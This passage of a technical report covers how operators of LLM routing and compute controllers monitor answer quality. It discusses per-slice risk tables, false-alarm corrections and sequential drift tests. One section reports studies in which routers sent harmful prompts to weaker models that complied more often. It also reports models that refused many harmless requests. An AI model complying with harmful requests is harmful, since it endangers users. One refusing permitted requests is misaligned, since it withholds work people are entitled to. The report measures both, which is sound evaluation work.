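Operators usually can't turn the variation off. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most providers either don't let users set the random seed or don't keep results reproducible when their infrastructure changes. It ran models and reasoning methods 30 times each and found that their results overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse their ranking. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, accessed through Amazon Bedrock, rejected the setting that normally reduces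 randomness, and that the interface offered no seed. An audit of many requests averages out much of this variation, but one pair of answers is weak evidence about a single request.

### Agents whose actions change the world

A shadow run assumes that the unused option would have received the same input. In a conversation, this holds only for the current reply, because the user's next message may depend on the answer they saw. For an agent, the assumption can fail after a single action.

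*The Replay Gap* measures how quickly this happens in software repair. The study stopped agents partway through a task, rebuilt their working environment, and let either the same model or a different one continue. After an early switch to a different model, about three quarters of runs took a different action at the first step. If an evaluator had relied on the old log, only 3% to 8% of the later steps would have been judged in a situation that really occurred. Some of the divergence was random variation, since one of the two models diverged from its own earlier run in more than 90% of cases. The study is a small pilot with models that solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, so it provides little evidence about how often a switch changes the final result.

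The operator can run a complete shadow agent if the environment can be copied, as with a code repository in a container. In the study, 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same status code as before. A complete run isn't possible on a live customer account, because the shadow agent can't issue a second refund or receive the customer's reply to an email it never sent. The operator can instead stop the shadow agent before its first irreversible action and compare that action with the one the live agent took. This would catch a refund to the wrong account, but not mistakes that only show up several steps later. To measure those, the operator has to assign real tasks at random between the options, preferably by moving some from the cheap model to the expensive one.

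## Tracking risk slice by slice

The operator gets scored requests from decision logs and audits. Their average score can stay almost level while one group of users gets much worse answers, so the operator needs separate figures for each group.

### The slice-by-option table

The core of a useful dashboard is a table with one row for each combination of slice and option. The table below covers one day of the running example and uses the 1,000 audited answers from the cheap model and 600 scored answers from the expensive model (200 per slice).

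| Slice | Option | Requests | Option share | Labels | Risk (95% interval) | Lost-correct risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Cheap | 63,000 | 90% | 400 | 4% (2.5–6.4%) | 2% | $126 |
| Everyday | Expensive | 7,000 | 10% | 200 | 3% (1.4–6.4%) | 0% | $154 |
| Code | Cheap | 6,000 | 30% | 300 | 20% (15.9–24.9%) | 14% | $12 |
| Code | Expensive | 14,000 | 70% | 200 | 8% (5.0–12.6%) | 0% | $308 |
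| Legal | Cheap | 1,000 | 10% | 300 | 25% (20.4–30.2%) | 18% | $2 |
| Legal | Expensive | 9,000 | 90% | 200 | 10% (6.6–14.9%) | 0% | $198 |

Each row's risk and lost-correct risk cover only the requests in that row. The expensive model's lost-correct risk is zero by definition, because using that model is full computation. A whole slice's figures are the averages of its rows, weighted by option share. For legal questions, the risk is 11.5% and the lost-correct risk is 0.1 × 18% = 1.8%.

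The operator can use the number of labels to see where more scoring would help. The 95% interval for legal risk runs from 7.7% to 15.3%, and almost all of that width comes from the expensive model, which answers nine tenths of the questions. Auditing more of the cheap model's legal answers would barely narrow this interval, but it would narrow the one for lost-correct risk, which depends only on the cheap model's row.

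Lost-correct risk remains a fair comparison even when routing within a slice isn't random, because both models answered the same audited requests.

### A rise that disappears in the average

Suppose the controller starts sending 50% of legal questions to the lower-compute model instead of 10%. In the same week, everyday requests grow from 70% to 75% of traffic and code shrinks from 20% to 15%.

| Slice | Traffic share | Risk | Mix part (points) | Within-slice part (points) |
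|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 70% → 75% | 3.9% → 3.9% | +0.195 | 0 |
| Code | 20% → 15% | 11.6% → 11.6% | −0.580 | 0 |
| Legal | 10% → 10% | 11.5% → 17.5% | 0 | +0.600 |
| All | | 6.2% → 6.4% | −0.385 | +0.600 |

People with legal questions now get 600 more wrong answers a day. If the newly diverted questions resemble the audited ones, legal lost-correct risk rises from 1.8% to 9%. Overall risk rises by only 0.215 points, because easy everyday requests have replaced some of the harder code requests. The daily bill falls from $800 to $660.

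The table splits the change in overall risk into two sums. Write *w* for a slice's share of traffic and *r* for its risk, with a prime for the new values:

ΔR = Σ (*w*′ − *w*) *r* + Σ *w*′ (*r*′ − *r*)

The mix part is the change that would have occurred if every slice had kept its old risk. The within-slice part is the change in the slices' risks, weighted by their new shares. If a slice's share and risk both change, this formula counts the combined effect in the within-slice part. Another version counts it in the mix part, so an operator should use the same version throughout.

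We can also use the split to compute overall risk at a fixed traffic mix, which is a better headline number. Weighting the new slice risks by the old traffic shares gives 0.7 × 3.9% + 0.2 × 11.6% + 0.1 × 17.5% = 6.8%. This figure leaves out the improvement in the mix, which had cancelled most of the harm.

The difference matters even more for detection. Suppose the operator knows the old risk *p*₀ and wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a rise to *p*₁ 80% of the time. The number of labelled requests needed is about:

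*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

| Measure | Before | After | Labelled requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal risk | 11.5% | 17.5% | About 200 |
| Overall risk at the old traffic mix | 6.2% | 6.8% | About 10,000 |
| Overall risk | 6.2% | 6.4% | About 79,000 |

At 1,000 labels a day, the operator would need 79 days to detect the overall rise. Even a plain random sample would contain 200 legal questions after two days. If the operator also has to estimate the old legal risk from a sample, the test needs about 425 legal questions from each period, still far fewer than 79,000 labels.

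The option share would reveal this problem even sooner, because a jump from 10% to 50% is obvious within a few dozen legal questions. Labels are essential for detecting when a model gets worse but the option share stays the same.

### Choosing the slices

A slice is worth tracking if the operator would act on a problem in it. Legal, medical and other high-stakes questions come first, even if they get little traffic. Products and platforms also need their own slices because a fault can affect some more than others, as Anthropic's 2025 routing error did. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently at different providers because each sets up its servers differently.

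Task type is a good slice to track next. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 recent models on 294 questions across seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model failed on 29 questions that another model answered correctly in both of two runs. Choosing one model for each task type recovered 21 of the 29, and choosing separately by language recovered two more. Lee chose the models and measured their success on the same questions, so these figures are probably optimistic. Each task type also came from a single source, so the effect of task type can't be separated from that of the dataset.

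A controller's escalation rate can still differ widely between languages. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated a cascade that escalated the half of all questions on which a small model was least confident. They tested three model families on three tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Across the nine combinations of family and task, the gap in escalation rate between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points.

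A gap in escalation between languages doesn't by itself show harm. In the 30-point case, giving every language the same quota lowered the accuracy of the worst-served language from 58.1% to 56.3%. English was the least escalated language in five of the nine combinations, and equal quotas would have raised its average accuracy by 1.35 points. The operator therefore needs to track both option share and risk for each language.

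Dialect and writing style are harder to track because few services record them. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2026 survey, warns that cost-driven routing could create unnoticed quality gaps for people who write in non-standard ways. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) tested a router that treats short texts as easy, using 37,704 sentences by learners of English and corrected versions of them. The router sent the learner's version to a weaker model than it chose for the corrected version in 1,272 cases, and to a stronger one in 474. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter.

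Koul also measured whether this routing made answers worse. On a separate set of 279 questions, the strongest model answered 60% correctly in standard English, 52% when software rewrote them in African American English, and 48% in Indian English. The additional loss from routing was not statistically significant. A dialect slice on a dashboard could therefore show high risk mainly because the models handle the dialect badly, rather than because of routing. Lost-correct risk helps distinguish the two causes because it excludes questions that the expensive model also gets wrong.

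The controller's own score provides another set of slices. For any controller that produces a score, the operator can divide requests into bands by score and check that risk falls as confidence rises. On difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, Hossen and colleagues found that small models were still wrong 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, in the fifth of cases where they were most confident. The larger models would have corrected 16% to 22% of those errors, but a cascade that escalates only uncertain answers would never send them those questions. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not apply to larger models.

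### Discovering failing groups automatically

Some failing groups won't match any field in the log. In the earlier example of tenants who described their problems in plain words, the log had no field for writing style. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that early discovery methods searched combinations of recorded categories, so they depended on someone having recorded the right ones. BehaviorBox instead looks for fine-grained groups of text on which two language models perform differently, which is close to what a router's operator wants to know.

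Many newer methods cluster requests by meaning. *AIA²* (2026) clusters them by both meaning and model behaviour. It argues that meaning alone isn't enough, because two requests on the same subject can produce very different behaviour. Clustering only by behaviour puts unrelated requests together. An operator could adapt this method by combining the text of audited requests with the audit results, to find subjects on which the cheap model keeps losing correct answers.

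Researchers usually test a slice-finding method by hiding a known failing group and checking whether the method recovers it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds its slices only from errors and checks how many of the ten most typical examples in each slice belong to the true group. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, it beat an earlier method by up to about 65 percentage points. But it works only on models that pass their predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, which ordinary language models don't have.

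People can also help define the group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked an annotator whether selected errors belonged to the same failing group. On a toxic comment classification task, their best methods reached competitive accuracy on several groups with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels. This would suit an operator who has noticed a few similar failures and wants to find the rest.

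These results show that the methods can recover groups that researchers already know about. They provide less evidence about unknown groups in live traffic, where a cluster of errors may be a coincidence. An operator should treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis and test it on requests the method hasn't seen.

### Small slices

Suppose the service has scored answers to 40 legal questions in Hindi and found eight wrong. The observed risk is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from 10.5% to 35%, so the slice may be no worse than legal questions in general or three times as risky.

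A minimum sample size can prevent the worst mistakes if it is large enough. When Zhang and colleagues ranked models by quality, they dropped any with fewer than ten sessions. Ten sessions without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Forty sessions without an error would lower that limit to about 7%.

The operator can also pool a small slice towards related ones. With *n* labels in the slice, the pooled estimate is:

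(*n* × slice's observed risk + *k* × risk of related slices) / (*n* + *k*)

The constant *k* is roughly μ(1 − μ)/τ², where μ is the average risk of the related slices and τ is the standard deviation of their true risks. If legal risk averages 11.5% across languages with a standard deviation of about 4 points, *k* is about 64. The estimate for Hindi legal questions becomes (40 × 20% + 64 × 11.5%) / 104 = 14.8%. With 400 labels and the same observed risk, it would be 18.8%, because the slice's own data would count for more.

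Pooling reduces random error, but it can delay the discovery of a real fault. If the true risk is 20%, a pooled estimate of 14.8% understates it. The dashboard should show the raw count beside the pooled figure, and an alert for a high-stakes slice should use that slice's own data. Slices that are pooled together should share a likely cause of failure. If the main difficulty is the law, for example, legal questions in other languages are a better reference for Hindi legal questions than everyday requests in Hindi.

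Results on very small slices also vary when nothing has changed. Lee ran every model on every question twice, with settings that should make output repeatable, and 5.37% of the scores still flipped between right and wrong. The flips almost cancelled out over all 4,116 scores, with 115 in one direction and 106 in the other. But each combination of task and language had only 14 questions, so a single flip changed a model's accuracy on that combination by 7 points.

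Mistakes in the slice labels delay the detection of changes in risk. Suppose 28% of the requests labelled legal are really everyday requests with a risk of 3.9%. When true legal risk rises from 11.5% to 17.5%, the dashboard shows a rise from 9.4% to 13.7%. The operator then needs about 320 labels to detect the change instead of 200.

### False alarms from many slices

With 30 independent slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% when no risk has changed. Bonferroni's correction lowers this chance to at most 5% by testing each slice at 5%/30, or 0.17%. The stricter test needs about 440 labelled legal questions to detect the rise to 17.5%, up from 200. With 300 slices, it would need about 600. The number of labels needed per slice grows slowly with the number of slices, but each new slice also needs its own labels.

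The operator can reduce the number of labels needed for the slices that matter most. If legal, medical and code requests each get a 1% false-alarm rate, the remaining slices can share the other 2%. Detecting the rise in legal risk then takes about 310 labels. The operator must choose these slices before looking at the results.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of raising any false alarm. The operator ranks the slices by p-value, the probability of a rise at least as large as the one observed if the true risk hadn't changed. With 30 slices and a limit of 10%, the six slices with the smallest p-values are all flagged if the sixth-smallest is at most 6 × 10%/30 = 2%. This suits a list of slices for an engineer to investigate, where an occasional false lead does little damage.

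Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured what such corrections cost in a related problem. They tested many candidate routers on one audit sample and approved one only if it appeared to meet fixed limits on error and coverage. Across 19 task families, an uncorrected check approved a router in 92% of cases. Other rules gave these results:

| Rule | Cases with an approved router | Approved routers that then broke a limit |
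|---|---|---|
| Safety margin of 10 points, no correction | 86% | 1.8% |
| Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's | 78% | 0.12% |
| Joint correction for all candidates, plus a 2-point margin | 72% | 0.21% |

The 10-point margin rejected fewer routers than either correction but let more failures through. An operator who monitors slices can also use a margin, ignoring rises too small to act on.

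Slices found by searching the data need extra care because the search picks out extreme results. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure called JANUS for checking them. Before looking at the errors, the auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the requests, such as whether the question is long. On part of the data, JANUS compares error rates for requests with and without each property, then shuffles the properties among requests to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. A property that passes this test must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the rest of the data.

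On 160 test questions about linked tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 65% of those that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, a search tool found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties tested.

The models may still have had weak spots, because in simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The rate reached 80% only for differences of about 36 points or more. When no real pattern existed, JANUS made a false report in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulated audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check. An operator can therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg, which is simpler, and wait to confirm a suspicious slice on the next week's traffic.

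All these corrections account for checking many slices once. Checking the same slices every day creates more chances for a false alarm, so it needs its own correction.

### Overlapping slices and unequal scoring

A request can belong to the legal slice, the Hindi slice and the mobile slice at once. Separating mix effects from within-slice effects requires groups that don't overlap, so the operator should calculate the split for one division of the traffic at a time. One fault can also trigger several alerts when slices overlap. In the table-lookup test, for example, five of the six patterns that JANUS confirmed involved the long chain of lookups.

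To account for overlap between slices, the operator can shuffle the errors among requests while keeping each request's slice labels fixed. After each shuffle, the operator recalculates every slice's difference and records the largest difference. A slice then triggers an alert only if its original difference exceeds the recorded maximum in 95% of shuffles. When slices overlap heavily, this test is usually less strict than Bonferroni's correction, which ignores the overlap.

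Overlap between slices can also make the wrong attribute seem to cause a difference in risk. Suppose 40% of Hindi requests and 10% of English ones are legal, and the rest are everyday requests. Even if language makes no difference to the risk of either kind, risk is 6.9% in Hindi and 4.7% in English. Comparing Hindi legal requests with English ones would show that the subject explains the gap.

Lee and Wong warn that unequal audit coverage can produce apparent differences between groups. Scoring the groups by different methods can do the same. Suppose people score the English answers, and the model judge from the earlier example (right on 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones) scores the Hindi answers. If the true error rate is 4% in both languages, the measured rate for Hindi will be 7.6% unless the operator corrects for the judge's mistakes.

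### Slices that need a measure of harm

Accuracy counts all errors equally, so it is a poor measure for requests that a model should sometimes refuse. For example, a slice of 1,000 requests might contain 50 that are harmful and 950 that are harmless but sound sensitive. Suppose one model complies with 10 harmful requests and refuses 19 harmless ones, while another complies with 2 and refuses 27. Both make 29 errors and so have the same accuracy, but moving the slice's traffic from the second model to the first raises the number of harmful answers from 2 to 10.

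Evidence suggests that routing can change such behaviour. The routers tested in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) sent most of a set of harmful prompts to the weaker model, which was more likely to comply. The study used GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, both now old, so its rates are a poor guide to current services. A router can still make the same mistake when harmful requests look easy and the cheaper model has weaker safeguards.

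Reasoning length matters too, but the direction of its effect varies by model. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran four open models with and without reasoning on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. Reasoning changed the usual decision to comply or refuse on at most 30% of prompts. With reasoning, three of the models tended to comply more often on both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. No model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and complying with harmless ones.

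Ri and colleagues also found that the decision rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. This suggests that turning reasoning off could affect refusals more than stopping it slightly early, at least for models like these. An operator who changes an effort setting should measure refusals before and after, rather than assume that more computation makes answers safer.

Harm should also be measured alongside unnecessary refusals, because a router judged only on harm would favour the model with the fewest harmful answers even if it refused many harmless requests. In a comparison of 44 models, *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that the model with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

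Each harm category may need its own slice. When Bhatti and Vaddina chose the safest model using some categories and tested it on others, its rate of harmful answers was 4.5 to 11.3 points higher than the rate for the safest model on the test categories. The gap was only 0.3 to 3 points when they split the prompts at random. A model that reliably refuses requests about weapons may therefore do much worse on self-harm.

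A slice needs these extra measures if refusal is sometimes the right response, or if a few of its errors could do far more damage than the rest. Medical advice qualifies, but most data extraction doesn't. Lee and Wong recommend reporting safety flags separately even when the router optimises one combined score. Otherwise an improvement in ordinary answers can offset a rise in harmful ones in that score.

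### Whether more slices are worth the noise

The case against fine slicing is strong. Ten subjects, five languages and three platforms make 150 slices. A budget of 1,000 labels a day would give each slice fewer than seven, so one wrong answer would move its estimated risk by about 15 points. Lee's results also suggest that fine divisions may add little. When models were chosen by task type and language, the chosen model missed only 6 of the 294 questions that another model could have answered. JANUS missed patterns because its samples were small, which shows how easily real differences can go undetected.

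But this objection applies mainly to measures that need labels. Counting traffic and option share takes almost no effort, so the operator can track both for all 150 slices and look into large changes. The operator can then reserve scored answers for a short list of slices chosen by stakes and task type, and add a discovered slice only after fresh data have confirmed it.

Before adding a slice to the short list, the operator should calculate how many labels are needed to detect the smallest rise in risk worth acting on. A slice with 20 requests a day needs ten days to provide 200 labels, even if people score every answer. For a slice that small, the operator has to rely on its option share and a fixed set of test questions for early warning.

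## Testing for harmful drift over time

A table of risk by slice covers only one day or one week, so the operator has to keep comparing new tables with old ones to find out whether users are getting worse answers. Signals that need no scored answers arrive first and cover all the traffic, but they can change when no users are harmed and can miss harm that affects many of them. Scored answers show whether a change does harm, but they are scarce and arrive late. An operator who checks them every day also needs a test designed for repeated checks.

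### Signals that need no scored answers

The operator can track the length, language and subject of requests, the distribution of the controller's scores, and each option's share of requests within each slice. The share of requests with scores close to the threshold is especially useful, because a rise means more of the controller's decisions are uncertain than at launch.

Escalation and retry rates are more informative about the answers. Suppose 30% of people who get a wrong legal answer ask again, and 5% of people who get a right one do. When legal risk rises from 11.5% to 17.5%, the retry rate rises from 7.9% to 9.4%. With 10,000 legal questions a day, that increase is more than five times the standard error, so it would show within a day. If people don't notice legal mistakes and ask again equally often after right and wrong answers, the retry rate doesn't change. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani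 and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, recommends that every deployment report its retry and human-review rates and where its escalations go.

They also propose a statistic for comparing two versions of a system:

D = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering or escalating. For a compute controller, the outcome is the option it chooses. The operator estimates D by running both versions on a fixed set of requests and counting the decisions that differ.

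Suppose the set contains 300 legal questions and the old version sends 30 of them to the cheap model. If the new version sends those 30 and another 120, D is 40%. If it sends 30 different questions instead, 60 decisions have changed and D is 20%, but a chart of option shares would not show the change because the cheap model's share is still 10%.

If a controller routes at random, the disagreement between two versions should be compared with the disagreement between two independent runs of the same version. The router in the running example picks the cheap model for a legal question with probability 10%, so two such runs would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of legal questions. Using the same random numbers for both versions removes this noise.

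Abbas and colleagues point out that a nonzero D isn't a failure, since an update may improve decisions. D also misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. Because the set is fixed, D can't reveal new kinds of traffic, so they recommend also testing each update on a fresh set.

The three changes introduced at the start, each of which raises overall risk from 6.2% to 6.8%, leave different traces:

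| Change | Slice mix | Legal questions sent to cheap model | Changed decisions on the fixed legal set | Scored risk by slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions grow to 18% of traffic | Moves | 10% | 0% | No change |
| Cheap model's error rate on code rises to 30% | Steady | 10% | 0% | Code rises from 11.6% to 14.6% |
| Half of legal questions go to the cheap model | Steady | 50% | 40% | Legal rises from 11.5% to 17.5% |

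Only scored answers reveal the second change, unless users react to the extra mistakes.

### Distribution tests and harm

A distribution test gives the operator a rule for deciding when an input has changed by more than chance. Pearson's chi-squared test is one of the simplest. It compares the number of requests in each category, *O*, with the number expected from a reference period, *E*:

X² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

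With three slices, chance alone pushes X² above 6.0 only 5% of the time.

Suppose a sample of 10,000 requests contains 7,200 everyday requests, 1,900 code requests and 900 legal questions. The running example's usual mix would give 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000, so X² = 5.7 + 5 + 10 = 20.7, and the test raises an alarm. No slice has become riskier, and overall risk has fallen from 6.2% to 6.0%. Larger samples make such alarms more frequent. On a full day's 100,000 requests, X² reaches 12.9 if everyday traffic grows from 70% to 70.5% and the other two slices each lose 0.25 percentage points.

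Now suppose the mix stays the same and an update raises the cheap model's error rate on code from 20% to 30%. Users get 600 more wrong answers a day, but X² stays in its usual range. A test on language, length or router score would miss the harm too, because the requests haven't changed.

A distribution test can miss harmful drift even when it includes outcomes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) examined a method that ranks each new case against all earlier ones by how well the model predicted it, and accumulates evidence of a shift when the ranks stop looking random. In their simulations, a change in the mix of classes cut accuracy by more than 10 points. The method couldn't detect the change when it was present from the start, because every case came from the same bad distribution. When 100 normal cases came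 first, the method detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

The method responded to gradual drift in much the same way whether the drift did little harm or a lot. It measures departures from a constant distribution, so its evidence of drift can even weaken once the new conditions have lasted long enough to look normal.

### The trouble with repeated looks

Testing the risk itself avoids these problems, but testing it every day lets false alarms build up, just as testing many slices does. With 60 independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and the expected number is three.

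Repeating a test on all the data collected so far raises the overall chance of a false alarm, though more slowly than testing each batch separately would, because the tests overlap. A two-sided 5% test repeated after each of 50 equal batches has about a one in three chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Bonferroni's correction works here too if the operator knows the number of tests in advance. For monitoring with no end date, Podkopaev and Ramdas consider a schedule that gives test number *i* a fraction 6/(π²*i*²) of the 5%, because these fractions add up to 1. With one test a day, the test on day 60 gets only 0.0008%, so its interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.6. In their simulation, this correction gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

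### The sequential risk test

That method is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often one checks the data. With 95% confidence, every interval in the series contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one check.

Podkopaev and Ramdas build a drift test from it in three steps. First, the operator scores a sample at launch and calculates an upper bound U on the launch risk. Next, after each newly scored answer, the operator updates a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, which is the average risk of all requests since monitoring began. Finally, the operator raises an alarm if

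Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the rise in risk that the operator is willing to tolerate. If the running risk has never passed the launch risk plus ε, a false alarm requires U to be too low or some Lₜ to be too high. Giving each of these errors a probability of at most 2.5% limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

The test requires a bounded loss, such as a right-or-wrong score. The deployed risk may jump, drift or fluctuate, but the version of the test for drifting risk assumes that the scored cases are independent. Messages from the same conversation are not independent, so an operator could sample at most one request per session and weight it for the session's length.

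Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a simple lower bound to analyse detection delay:

Lₜ = average loss − [ln(1/δ)/λ + Vₜψ(λ)/λ] / *t*, where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, and Vₜ is the sum of squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it. The operator fixes λ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. A larger λ makes the bound tighter early on and looser later.

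Suppose the operator of the running example scored 2,000 legal answers at launch and found 230 wrong. The launch risk is 11.5% with an upper bound of 13%. With a tolerance of one point, the alarm line is 14%. Suppose legal risk is 17.5% from the first day of monitoring, and the observed rate matches it exactly. With δ = 2.5% and λ = 0.2, the lower bound rises as follows:

| Legal answers scored | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
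|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on running risk | 6.6% | 12.1% | 14.0% | 14.2% |

The bound crosses the threshold just after 1,000 answers, or about ten days at 100 randomly chosen answers a day. An ordinary lower limit would cross it after about 450 answers, so being able to check the results at any time slightly more than doubles the number of labels needed.

The published experiments used image classifiers, not language models, but they show that the test can separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then showed it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. With a tolerance of 10 points, only the shift consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm, even though it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment with three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently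 triggered the alarm.

### Replacing labels with predicted errors

Scoring 100 legal answers a day costs $300 at the earlier assumed price of $3 each. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) avoid this cost by training a second model to predict the first model's errors. Those predictions are often inaccurate, so the method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off for predicted error above which most cases do have large errors. It then tracks the share of live cases above the cut-off instead of averaging the predicted errors. The alarm rule is similar to Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

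The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of cases the predictor wrongly flags, averaged over the time since launch, is no higher than in the launch data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in about half of their experiments. In the others, the share was often less than one percentage point too high.

They compared the method with simply putting predicted errors into the original test. The first experiment used more than 7,000 simulated shifts in four tabular datasets. The second used US census data to predict income, and tested models trained on one state in 2014 on data from other states and years.

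| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shifts | Share above the cut-off | 83% | 11% |
| Simulated shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census data | Share above the cut-off | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census data | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

On the more realistic census data, the better method still missed half of the harmful shifts, but it raised few false alarms. Amoukou and colleagues also tested Detectron, another label-free detector, which trains a second classifier to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it on new data. Before any shift had occurred, Detectron raised a false alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 trials with 100 new cases and in 1,493 of 1,700 with 1,000. Training can often produce a second classifier that disagrees with the first on unfamiliar data even when the first is right.

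For a compute controller, an error predictor's main weakness is that its only input is the request. When an update makes the cheap model worse at code, the requests look the same, so the predicted errors don't change and the monitor raises no alarm. A router's own score is an error predictor of this kind. If the router misclassifies tenants' plainly worded legal questions as easy everyday ones, a monitor built on its score will do the same. Adding features of the answer, such as a model judge's verdict, could reveal some of these errors, but the operator would need labels to find out how many.

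### Correcting predictions with a few true labels

The prediction-powered method of Zhang and colleagues keeps a small stream of true labels. At each step, it estimates risk as

η × (average predicted loss on unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η × predicted loss) on labelled cases

The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. Suppose a model judge marks 16% of 1,500 legal answers wrong. On another 100 answers, people mark 19 wrong and the judge marks 18. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 16% + (19% − 18%) = 17%.

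If both groups are random samples of the same traffic, the predicted losses cancel out on average, so even a bad judge doesn't bias the estimate. A judge that becomes more lenient over time doesn't bias it either, because the correction uses fresh human scores. The correction is wrong, however, if people score only the answers that look suspicious.

The language-model experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model answering benchmark questions. Each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. Harder questions entered the stream from step 200, and the true running risk passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered test raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test using only true labels raised one at about step 530. In an image experiment, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm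 in that experiment.

Better predictions shortened the wait for an alarm. With η adjusted from past data, the alarm came on average at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B's predictions and at step 450 with GPT-4.1's. All these tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wanted a 5% chance would wait longer.

In the running example, the earlier judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it scored 15 answers for every one that people score, then by the delay formula, with the best η of about 0.64, the alarm at a legal risk of 17.5% would come after about 800 human scores instead of 1,000. At the earlier prices, the operator would save $600 in human review and spend $120 on the judge.

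A bad judge can make the test slower than using human scores alone. Relying on predictions widens the range of values each estimate can take, so the confidence sequence has to allow for larger errors. If η is fixed at 1 and the judge accepts 60% of correct answers and rejects 49% of wrong ones, the alarm would need about 2,700 human scores. Lowering η avoids most of this delay.

### Why a running average reacts slowly

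The ten-day alarm assumed that legal risk was high from the start. Suppose instead that it stays at 11.5% for 90 days and then jumps to 17.5%. After *d* more days, the running risk has risen by

6 × *d* / (90 + *d*) percentage points

The monitor responds more slowly the longer the service has worked well. The average takes 45 days to rise by two points, but after a full year at 11.5%, it would take about half a year.

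This delay would occur even if the operator knew each day's true risk, and sampling error adds to it. With 100 scored answers a day and the alarm line at 14%, the lower bound takes just over 100 days to cross the line if the operator chose a λ suited to a sample that large. With λ = 0.2, which worked well when the risk was high from the start, it takes about 190 days.

A temporary fault may never trigger an alarm based on a running average. Anthropic's lower default effort level in Claude Code lasted 34 days. If a fault of that length raised legal risk to 17.5% after 90 good days, the running average would peak 1.6 points above its starting level and then fall. A running average is a reasonable way to check whether a service has delivered its promised average quality since launch, but it is a poor measure of the quality users get now.

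Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the risk has exceeded a limit at any moment. They treat monitoring as a series of bets that the risk is above the limit *r*. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money, and after *t* scored answers has

Mₜ = Π (1 + λᵢ(*zᵢ* − *r*))

where *zᵢ* is the loss on answer *i* and λᵢ is the stake, which the operator must set before seeing that loss. If the risk never exceeds *r*, no strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that Mₜ ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The operator raises an alarm when it does.

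With *r* = 14% and a stake of 0.29, each wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.25 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.96. At a risk of 17.5%, the money reaches 40 units, the alarm level for δ = 2.5%, after roughly 800 answers. But with a fixed stake, the bets lose almost all the money during 90 days at a risk of 11.5%, and winning it back after the jump would take more than 200 days. Their method allows the stake to change with past results, which limits such losses. The operator can also discard the old results.

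### Windows, restarts and change detectors

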